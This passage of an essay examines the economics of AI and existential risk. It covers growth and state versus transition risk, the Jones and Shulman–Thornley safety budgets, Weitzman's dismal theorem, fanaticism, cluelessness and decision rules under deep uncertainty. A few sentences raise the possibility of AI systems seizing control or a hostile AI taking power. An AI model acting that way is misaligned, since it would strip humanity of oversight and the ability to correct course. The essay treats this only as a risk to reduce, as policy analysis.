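Thorstad and Growiec and Prettner all assume that later welfare counts only if someone survives to enjoy it. In Thorstad's simple model, a higher risk lowers the expected value of the future but also leaves more risk to remove, and the two effects cancel. Growiec and Prettner's equations contain no option to reduce M, so their conclusion about prevention comes from the rise in impatience alone. That conclusion is reasonable for a research programme that would take 50 years to produce results, but it doesn't hold for a measure that immediately cuts this year's risk by a tenth, which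 removes ten times as much risk when M is 1% as when it is 0.1%. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will work, but this covers most of what anyone would seriously propose.

They also want to explain why societies neglect extinction, whereas Thorstad asks how valuable preventing it is. The mechanism is probably a weak explanation. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. Adding a percentage point to that rate for extinction risk would hardly change their behaviour.

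### Why standing still is not safe

If risk falls later, it may be better to reach the safer period sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that earlier economic models treat stagnation as perfectly safe. It isn't safe if dangerous technologies already exist. Nuclear weapons, for example, wouldn't disappear if research stopped.

Suppose today's technology carries an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the next stage carries 0.5%, and the stage after that is safe. If each dangerous stage lasts 50 years, the annual risks add up to 30%, and humanity has about a 74% chance of surviving both. If each stage lasts half as long, the annual risks add up to 15%, and the chance rises to 86%. Stopping at today's stage keeps the annual risk at 0.1%, but the risk never ends. The chance of surviving 300 years is 74%, and over longer periods it falls towards zero.

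Someone who cares mainly about the next century should therefore prefer to stop, while someone who cares about the distant future should prefer to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in slides from January 2025 that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum thread about an early version of the paper, a commenter had noticed that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years of the paper's graphs, which ran for hundreds of years.

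The argument for speed requires a safe stage to reach. If technology stays dangerous forever, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

### Buying safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a safer stage because they think richer people will pay more for safety. Economists have proposed a similar pattern for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to prioritise clean air.

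In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who decides how much of what the economy can produce to give up for safety. In their main example, doubling the level of technology doubles the annual risk if people consume everything they can. At any given level of technology, consuming only half of what they could cuts the risk to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology, keeps its old level of consumption and spends the rest on safety therefore halves its risk.

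At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and extra consumption does them a lot of good. As they get richer, the value of their lives rises relative to the value of extra consumption, as in Jones's model, so the planner spends a growing share of output on safety and the risk starts to fall. It falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival only if γ is above 1. Otherwise extra consumption stays so valuable that catastrophe is eventually certain even under the best policy. The median economist in the discounting survey chose a γ of exactly 1, just too low to meet this condition.

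With γ at 1.5, growth of 2% and a current risk of about 0.1% a year, humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. If that let humanity last 8,700 centuries, the 0.7 points would be worth about 60 centuries. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, removing all of this century's danger is worth only one century.

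### Risk from the change itself

*State vs. step risk*, a reference page that credits the distinction to Bostrom, separates the risk of being in a situation from the risk of moving to a new one. The chance of an asteroid strike grows with every year people remain exposed to it. The risk from an experiment that might go wrong comes from running it and doesn't depend on how long people waited beforehand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call these state risk and transition risk.

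Faster progress reduces state risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. Its effect on transition risk depends on whether taking each step faster makes it more dangerous. In Jones's models, each step carries the same risk at any speed, so faster progress brings the risk sooner without changing the total. If going twice as fast makes each step twice as dangerous, the total transition risk doubles.

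The table applies that last assumption to two imaginary worlds, each with a total risk of 10% at today's speed. It adds the two risks, which is a good approximation when they are small.

| Speed of progress | World with mostly state risk | World with mostly transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 16% + 1% = 17% | 4% + 4% = 8% |
| Today's | 8% + 2% = 10% | 2% + 8% = 10% |
| Twice today's | 4% + 4% = 8% | 1% + 16% = 17% |

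Stopping forever would avoid all transition risk but leave people exposed to state risk indefinitely. In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the speed that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's business blog post *Strategy* (2026), this speed can be finite but stays positive as long as there is any state risk. The post itself tells executives that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". But in the world with mostly transition risk, the best speed is half of today's, so it would be wrong to advise doubling it.

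Policy can make faster progress safer even when hurried experiments are more dangerous, because a planner who sees more danger spends more on safety. This works best when one measure, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, covers many experiments, and less well for equipment that every laboratory has to buy. If safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, faster technological progress can outpace them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up technology under a fixed policy turns possible survival into certain catastrophe.

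### How the argument changed

Aschenbrenner wrote the 2020 version alone. He divided the economy into a consumption sector and a safety sector, each with its own technology, and made risk depend on how much each produced. He found that faster growth raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, a view he summed up in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* as "it is growth that leads to safety". He allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and research brought rapidly diminishing returns.

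Thorstad objected that people who fear AI and engineered diseases blame technology, not consumption. In the later versions, risk depends on the level of technology and on policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his criticism, and it does answer that part of it. They also added transition risk, so while the 2020 version favours faster growth during the dangerous period, the 2025 version leaves open the possibility that growth could be too fast.

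### How well AI fits

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who spends the right amount on safety, given how much the planner values the future. Real governments have weaker incentives, because each country pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. The 2024 version of the paper cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual policy falls far short even at a conventional discount rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing technology would reduce total risk only if these policy failures were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. A race between AI developers could cause a failure that severe, but it is harder to judge whether the failure would last.

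They also assume that a society with better technology can always make itself safer without consuming less than before. Thorstad's counterexample is asteroids. Extra workers can't stop a large one without new technology, and a device that could push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Controlling a superintelligent AI may likewise require knowledge that money can't buy quickly. In the 2024 simulation, the annual risk rises for about 25 more years and then takes roughly 145 years to halve. Many specialists expect the decisive AI systems much sooner than that, before people are rich enough to change their priorities, and greater wealth later won't help if those systems seize control.

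The case for speed is strongest when all technologies advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may do more good than changing the overall pace. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that a few years of putting safer technologies first could be valuable if transformative AI is near. Speeding up AI alone could bring forward its dangers but not the means to control it. AI that automated research might also speed up safety work, but someone would first have to take the transition risk of building and launching it. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that accepting the dangers of stagnation still leaves open whether to accelerate, favour safer technologies or stop.

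These disputes don't divide neatly by profession. Trammell is an economist and Thorstad a philosopher, but both worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and both weight the future by the chance of reaching it. They differ in their forecasts of whether wealth and policy will reduce the danger.

That forecast can decide how long to delay AI. Suppose a planner cares only about humanity's long-run survival, and AI launched today would carry a 10% risk of extinction but would end all other dangers if it succeeded. Safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. If the other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, Bostrom's timing formula gives a best wait of about 22 years, by which time the AI risk is about 1%. At 1% a year, the best wait is about 16 months.

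## What present people would pay for safety

A planner who waits for AI to become safer is relying on safety research, which someone has to fund. Economists and longtermists disagree less about this spending than about whether to use AI at all. Suppose AI is coming whatever the planner decides. If it goes well, the future is worth W1, so cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of W1. The value of a future without AI does not affect this calculation. Longer lives, greater wealth and more descendants all raise W1, so each is a reason to spend more on safety. In the cutoff formula, by contrast, a more valuable future could raise or lower the acceptable risk.

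### The price of a 1% risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at $10 million or more. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's average output per person in the US (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, the payment comes to nearly 6% of GDP a year, and Jones suggests that spending 5% could be justified. The calculation counts only people alive today.

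Jones compares this with Covid-19. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, Americans limited their activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. Another weakness is that people who stayed away from restaurants in 2020 lowered their own risk, while money for AI safety protects everyone equally, so each person can hope that others will pay.

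The $100,000 is also the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk, so the right budget depends on how far spending can reduce it.

### How the model sets a budget

In Jones's model, a catastrophe may happen once, at the end of a dangerous period that lasts ten years in the baseline. Until then, people give up a share of GDP each year to make it less likely. Without any spending the risk is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, and a second year's GDP removes half of what is left. If total spending equals n years of GDP, then

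risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)ⁿ.

With γ = 2, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years, this spending adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, removes two-thirds of the removable risk, and leaves a total risk of 0.67%.

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones's approximate condition for this is

effectiveness × years of spending × value of removing the removable risk < 1.

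Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, here 0.5. Removing all of that risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, which is 0.5% of a remaining life worth about 120 years of consumption, after allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older when the danger comes. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, which is above 1, so spending is worthwhile. The product would fall below 1 if the initial risk were only 0.1%, or if money were five times less effective.

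Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model ten million times with random values. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, so only 1.8% of the runs produced a budget between zero and 1%.

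Jones then counts one later generation as large as today's population, with each new life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises the baseline budget to 29.5% of GDP and the simulation's average to 18.4%, and lowers the share of runs with no spending to 15%.

### Counting every year's cost

These budgets are too high by the model's own valuation. Removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, yet the baseline plan costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The equations use ten years of spending to calculate the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

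If the cost covers all ten years, the condition for spending nothing no longer depends on the number of years. The product is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3 (0.42 without the approximation), and the best baseline budget is zero. The table compares the two versions, keeping Jones's other assumptions.

| Case | Budget from the published equation | Budget with every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1% risk | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
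| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| One later generation counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With this correction, people who care only about themselves should spend nothing until the risk passes about 2.4%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% and so would not pay, while someone who accepted the AI researchers' median of 5% would give up a twelfth of GDP. Some spending would be justified in roughly 15% of the simulation runs, instead of two-thirds. Counting later generations also matters more than in the published results, because at a 1% risk it raises the justified budget from nothing to a large sum.

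### How much safety the first dollars buy

Optimal safety spending in the corrected model is zero, largely because of the assumption that safety is extremely expensive. In the baseline, spending a year of US GDP (about $28 trillion) would remove only a quarter of the total risk. Spending $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, expect far more from the same sum. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. They list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear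 agreements and research on AI safety. They judge that these would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

They deliberately use unfavourable numbers in their cost-benefit calculation. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of nine billion, so the measures would save an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. So the measures pass the test even if the US government ignores foreigners and everyone not yet born. If the measures cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think more realistic, and ordinary official values are used, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

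The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and they think the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. Someone who thought the total risk was only 0.1% could not accept this estimate, because the measures would then have to remove all of the risk.

The choice of official standard also matters. Health economists often value a year of healthy life at $100,000, which would make the 0.1-point cut worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth, although Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still be worth their cost.

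Almost all the money in their package is for pandemics. They allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so the package as a whole is weak evidence about spending on AI. But $10 billion is a small enough sum that, even on their least favourable values, the AI part would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

Early spending may achieve a lot even if later spending achieves little. Jones's formula makes the first dollar only slightly more effective than the millionth, but a neglected field probably has some cheap, useful work to do. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites estimates that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. Both numbers have surely grown, but 1% of US GDP would have given each of those 400 people $700 million a year, which suggests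 that a very large budget would be hard to spend well at first.

### What longtermism adds

Shulman and Thornley think the usual longtermist argument is too demanding to guide a democratic government. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. They could build underground colonies whose residents never leave, or cut pensions and medical care to pay for more protection. Voters would reject such policies, so Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

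They argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary test and make later ones less useful. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25.

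Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. If each American would give $5, that would provide $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could raise the amount by persuasion. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, prompting people to consider long-term consequences raised the share who judged extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%, and telling them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today raised it to 77%.

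The claim that ordinary policy would do almost as well is plausible for research budgets, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the remaining gap. It is less plausible if slowing AI down turns out to be the most effective protection against it. The main drawback of slowing AI would be delayed medicine and wealth, and Shulman and Thornley count very cautious regulation among the burdens voters would refuse.

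### Paying out of a fortune

*The Economics of p(doom)* gives the largest figures. With logarithmic utility, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year after AI takes over, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The planner would give up a quarter of consumption to remove a 1% immediate risk and a further 1% risk of extinction 50 years later.

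Giving up 87.5% of consumption is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because most of it would come out of wealth that AI would create. People would start with an eighth of today's consumption, but 30% growth would return them to today's level in about seven years. If growth stayed at 1.75% and a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's earlier work, the planner would give up about 48% to remove the same risk. If growth were still 30% and only the value of life changed, the planner would give up about 80%, so the units problem that distorted the paper's risk cutoffs matters much less here.

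This amount is also the most that complete safety is worth, not a recommended budget. The calculation leaves out how much safety the money would buy, so it can show that current spending is too low only if more spending would reduce the risk.

### From one person's risk to everyone's

All these calculations except the last rely on the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from choices such as taking a riskier job for higher pay. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) point out that this value measures responses to small changes in risk. It doesn't show what people would pay to escape a large chance of death, and summing it across a population may not be valid. At $10 million each, 330 million American lives would be worth almost 120 years of US GDP, which the country could never pay.

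Martin and Pindyck convert pandemic deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. If a life is worth seven times a person's lifetime consumption and γ is 2, a pandemic that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. They find that people should be willing to give up more than 10% of consumption permanently to avert major pandemics.

They don't apply the formula to extinction, where it can fail badly. It would make everyone's death equivalent to an 88% fall in everyone's consumption. After that fall, the average American would still have about $7,000 a year, more than billions of people live on now.

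The objection is serious for budgets of 10% or 20% of GDP but much weaker for Shulman and Thornley's proposal. Their measures would cut each American's risk of death by about one in 18,000 a year, close to the risks of around one in 10,000 that researchers often study. They would cost about $1,200 per person over the decade. Anyone who thinks deaths are worse when many people die together has a reason to pay more.

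### Several catastrophes and one budget

A country that paid the full value of avoiding every danger could run out of money. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two disasters, each of which will halve future consumption unless people avert it. With γ = 2, averting either one is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so both seem worthwhile. But once people have paid to avert one, averting the other is worth only a third of what they have left and still costs 35%, so they should avert only one. Evaluating each project separately is guaranteed to work only if utility is logarithmic.

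Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to rough estimates for seven real dangers. With γ = 2, society should avert five of them and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With γ = 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They didn't include AI, but adding it could change which of the others are worth averting.

This matters more when the budget is larger. Averting each of their seven dangers costs 1% to 4% of consumption, forever. Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs about 0.14% of US GDP a year for a decade, which would hardly change the value of the next dollar, whereas a plan to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI alone would change it a great deal.

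Extinction also differs from the disasters in that example because other threats to survival make preventing extinction from AI less valuable, as in Thorstad's constant-risk model. Averting a disaster that reduces consumption becomes more valuable when there are other threats to consumption, since people who may become poor need what they can save more.

### How much more, and whether to stop

Economists and longtermists can agree that governments should spend more on AI safety but disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much. Some of that gap arises because they calculate different things. Shulman and Thornley add up the cost of particular measures, Jones looks for the best budget, and *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates the most that people would pay for complete safety. The rest comes from real disagreement about how high the risk is, how much of it spending can remove, and how much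 later generations count. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% could both support spending $10 billion, but they would disagree about spending a trillion more.

People who agree on a safety budget may still disagree about whether to go ahead with AI, because some risk may remain whatever they spend. In the corrected version of Jones's model, a planner who faces a 10% risk spends 15.8% of GDP a year and still faces a 6.7% risk at the end. For γ = 2 and 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk by Jones's earlier cutoffs is 4.9% if AI only makes people richer and 29% if it also halves the death rate, so the planner should proceed only in the second case. A longtermist who thinks AI would add little to a long future might support the same budget but refuse to use AI even at a 0.1% risk.

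## Deep uncertainty: deciding without reliable probabilities

A planner who compares a remaining risk of 6.7% with a cutoff of 4.9% has to trust the 6.7%, and nobody has good evidence for such an exact figure. A life insurer faces a known risk, because records of millions of earlier customers allow it to predict what share of its 60-year-old customers will die this year. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% has no such records. That figure is a subjective probability, which expresses one person's confidence, and someone equally well informed may say 5%. Under deep uncertainty, no single probability is well supported, and a careful person might say only that the risk is between 0.1% and 8%.

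The best plan can depend heavily on the annual extinction risk, as Jones shows with made-up figures. With logarithmic utility, it is best to run AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and never to start if it is 2%, and Jones writes that the range of uncertainty "surely includes both". If a planner gives each figure a 50% chance, the best plan is to run AI for about seven and a half years, which doubles consumption and carries a total extinction risk of about 11%. But this calculation requires a probability for each figure, and a planner under deep uncertainty has no grounds for choosing one.

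Deciding by a cutoff doesn't require an exact probability when the whole range of plausible risks lies on one side of it. If AI makes people richer and also halves the death rate, the cutoff is 29%, so someone who is sure the risk is below 8% needs no exact figure. But the cutoff drops to 4.9% if AI only makes people richer, and the risk could then be on either side of it.

Charles Manski's *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty* observes that economists have generally assumed a planner who knows enough to find the best action. Some would give up on the usual calculations when that assumption fails. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh concedes that unknown probabilities make expected values harder to use. He argues that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would be worse, because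 the analysis offers a disciplined way to account for how much extinction would destroy.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) that the usual calculation can break down even when a planner assigns a probability to every outcome. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries. The answer depends on how much good the extra unit would do, averaged over all possible futures. If c is future consumption as a multiple of today's, an extra unit is worth 1/c^γ, with γ > 0, so it is worth most in the futures where people are poorest.

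Suppose that growth over the two centuries follows a bell curve with a known average μ and a known spread s. The price people should pay today is then

price = exp(−ρ − γμ + ½γ²s²),

where ρ is pure time preference over the whole period. This is an ordinary finite number. A larger spread raises it, because people want more insurance against being poor.

But economists have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, so a planner should average over all the values it might have. The resulting distribution looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails, which make extreme outcomes much more likely. As the collapse in consumption gets deeper, its probability shrinks slowly, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. That value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so its average is infinite.

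In a simplified example with γ = 2, each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. Whether the total stays finite depends on how quickly larger falls become less likely.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, thin tail | Value × chance | Chance, fat tail | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
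| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

With the thin tail, the products add up to about 0.11 however far the table continues. With the fat tail, each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman's model has an even fatter tail, which leads to a result called the dismal theorem. The price of a guaranteed unit is infinite for any γ above zero. If γ is above 1, expected welfare also has no lower bound, and people should accept any sacrifice that leaves them something to live on.

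More research doesn't remove the problem. Extreme events are rare, so any finite amount of evidence contains few of them and leaves the tail too fat. Weitzman estimated a 5% chance that climate change would cause more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these estimates "unbelievably crude". He concluded that the vaguer the probability of an extreme disaster is, the more it should worry a cautious person, whereas people often dismiss such figures as too speculative to act on.

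### Capping the loss

Weitzman proposed capping the loss at the value people place on survival. The cap resembles the value of a statistical life, but applies to civilisation or to life on Earth. He didn't recommend that people give up nearly everything they have to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in two centuries, and nobody thinks they should.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution is important, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In a later paper on extreme events, he traced the infinite expected loss to a combination of fat tails and unlimited exposure. If losses are limited, the expected loss is finite however fat the tail.

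Weitzman anticipated part of this reply. He argued that even if physics limited warming, economists would still know almost nothing about the damage from extreme warming, so their uncertainty about welfare would remain practically unlimited. He was right that a limit on temperature isn't enough, but a limit on the loss of welfare would be enough.

Extinction provides such a limit. With γ = 2, Jones's curve gives a year of life a utility of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. That is 6 today and −993 for someone living on a thousandth of today's consumption. Death counts as zero, so the theorem's infinite loss comes from survivors who have almost nothing and whom the formula treats as far worse off than the dead. If nothing can be worse than extinction, the loss per person is at most the value of a life, and a planner who maximises expected welfare needs only the average probability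 of extinction. Futures of extreme suffering would bring the problem back, because nothing limits how far below zero utility could fall in them.

The cap makes the answer finite, but not necessarily small. Weitzman expected the value of survival to be very large, and the size of the cap then largely determines what people should pay. A longtermist who adds 10¹⁶ future lives to the 8 billion present ones would set the cap more than a million times higher than an economist who counts only present lives.

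### Tiny chances of enormous value

Philosophers have a similar problem, which they call fanaticism. A decision rule is fanatical if it ranks any guaranteed benefit below a tiny chance of a large enough one. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of securing a future with 10²⁷ people in it. The expected gain is 10 million lives, so a planner who maximises expected lives prefers the project to saving a million people for certain, even though the project will almost surely achieve nothing.

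If the true chance were 1 in 10²⁴, the project would add only a thousand lives on average, and the planner should save the million people. No evidence could distinguish those two chances. Economists and philosophers both face this problem when they multiply an uncertain probability by an unlimited value. In Weitzman's model that value is the loss from a collapse, and in the philosophers' example it is the number of future lives. It can also be the benefit of AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, if welfare with AI is infinite, the planner builds AI at any immediate extinction risk below 100%, so risk estimates of 1% and 99% lead to the same decision.

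Philosophers can avoid fanaticism by capping value, as economists do when they choose a γ above 1. But a cap on the value of the whole future implies that once enough people are sure to live well, another trillion happy lives hardly matter. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* finds interesting arguments for a cap on moral value, but no strong grounds for concluding that preventing existential catastrophe should be the overriding aim.

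Another response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion, but people can divide events as finely as they like. A 1% risk of extinction can be divided into a hundred million scenarios, each with a chance of one in ten billion, and a planner who ignored every one of them would ignore the whole risk.

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because rejecting it also has strange consequences. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of gambles in which each step makes success slightly less likely and the prize far larger. Giving up the certainty of saving some people for a 99% chance of saving ten times as many seems worthwhile, and so does each later step. After 2,000 steps, the chance of success is about one in 540 million. Anyone who prefers the original certainty to that last gamble must reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements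 adds up to an improvement.

Longtermists can also reply that the probabilities involved in AI risk are not tiny. That is true for Jones's planner, who is deciding whether to accept a 5% risk of extinction, and people take odds like that seriously in ordinary life. But a small donor does face tiny probabilities. If $1 billion removes 0.001 percentage points of risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, a $100 donation has a one in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe. People can reject fanaticism, and with it the longtermist case for that donation, and still want governments to be very careful about AI.

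### Effects of unknown sign

Even a planner who will multiply small probabilities by large values needs to know whether an action's effects are good or bad. Cluelessness is the problem that we may be unable to estimate an action's long-run effects, or even tell whether they are good or bad overall. For example, a bednet that saves a child also changes who will be born in every later generation, and some of those people will do great good or great harm.

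Greaves has argued that uncertainty about an action's distant effects is often harmless. If there is no more reason to expect a saved child's descendants to include a tyrant than a great doctor, the two possibilities cancel. Deciding is harder when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Safety research might prevent an AI catastrophe, or it might reassure people enough to launch a system they would otherwise have held back. These two effects would come about in different ways, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

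Preventing extinction seems to avoid only some of this uncertainty. Extinction is permanent and its effect on the number of future people is clear, but survival is valuable to the future only if the future is good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may be largely or completely ignorant of whether it will be, and finds that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities. Animal welfare adds to the doubt. Leigh's lecture cites O'Brien's argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, so total animal welfare on Earth may already be negative. On that view, human survival might matter mainly because people could one day reduce this suffering, but they might also spread it.

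How much uncertainty it takes to undermine the longtermist argument depends on whether one is willing to name a single probability. Suppose the future will contain 10¹⁶ lives that are either all good or all equally bad. At even odds, the two possibilities cancel and only present people count. At odds of 51 to 49 in favour of a good future, the expected value is 2 × 10¹⁴ good lives, 25,000 times the number of people alive today, so a slight lean towards optimism restores the argument. But someone who will say only that the chance of a good future lies between 40% and 60% gets an expected value anywhere from minus 2 × 10¹⁵ to plus 2 × 10¹⁵ lives, which gives no guidance.

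Longtermists can answer that if humanity survives, later generations may learn more about what makes a future good and steer towards it, whereas nobody can undo extinction. This reply is strong if people remain in control and become wiser, but much weaker if a dictator or a hostile AI takes power, because people who realised that the future was going badly could then do nothing about it.

Others hope to limit cluelessness by arguing that nearly all effects fade with time, except those on existential risk. Forethought responds that values and institutions could become locked in during this century. If so, actions that don't change the risk of extinction may still have lasting effects, and it may be just as hard to tell whether those effects are good or bad.

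### One range, several verdicts

Suppose welfare is 95.1 without AI, 100 with successful AI and zero after extinction. Developing AI then raises expected welfare only if the probability of extinction is below 4.9%. If that probability could lie anywhere from 0.1% to 8%, the midpoint of the range is 4.05%, which is below the cutoff.

| Choice | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 4.05% | Risk is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
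| Use AI | 99.9 | 95.95 | 92 |
| Never use AI | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 |

A planner who takes the midpoint of the range as the best estimate uses AI, because 95.95 is more than 95.1. A planner who follows the worst-case rule, which economists call maxmin, judges each choice by the least favourable probability in the range. Using AI then scores 92, which is lower than the score for never using it. Two planners with the same evidence and values therefore reach opposite decisions because they follow different rules.

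Other rules give different results. Under minimax regret, which Manski has considered for medical treatments, the planner chooses the option that could fall least far short of the best choice. Using AI when the risk is 8% loses 3.1 points, and not using it when the risk is 0.1% loses 4.8, so the planner goes ahead. A planner who takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases also goes ahead unless the worst case gets more than 61% of the weight. Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed ranking one policy above another only if it is better under every plausible belief. That rule does not rank the two options here.

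The midpoint is less neutral than it looks, because there is more than one way to calculate it. If the range ran from 0.1% to 20%, the ordinary midpoint would be about 10%, and the planner would stop. Someone who thinks about risk in multiples might instead choose 1.4%, which is about 14 times the bottom of the range and a fourteenth of the top, and would go ahead. If neither has a reason for their method, they disagree only because they follow different conventions.

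Worst-case reasoning avoids that choice, but if the risk is really 0.1%, the maxmin planner gives up 4.8 points, almost the entire benefit of AI. The rule also gives a lot of influence to whoever sets the top of the range. Adding one pessimist who says 8% to a hundred experts who say 1% would change the decision, and adding a hundred more optimists would not reverse it.

The maxmin rule also doesn't always favour leaving AI alone, because a world without AI has a worst case too. Considering the worst case only for AI would prejudge the choice against it. Suppose that other dangers might carry a total extinction risk of up to 10%, and that successful AI would end them. Never using AI then scores 85.6 in its worst case, compared with 92 for AI, so the maxmin planner chooses AI.

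These calculations use the worst probability in the range. A cruder version of the rule ignores probabilities and compares choices only by their worst outcomes. Bostrom remarked that it would have us all "partying as if there were no tomorrow". Humanity could go extinct whatever anyone does, so every choice has the same worst outcome and the rule gives no reason to prefer one over another.

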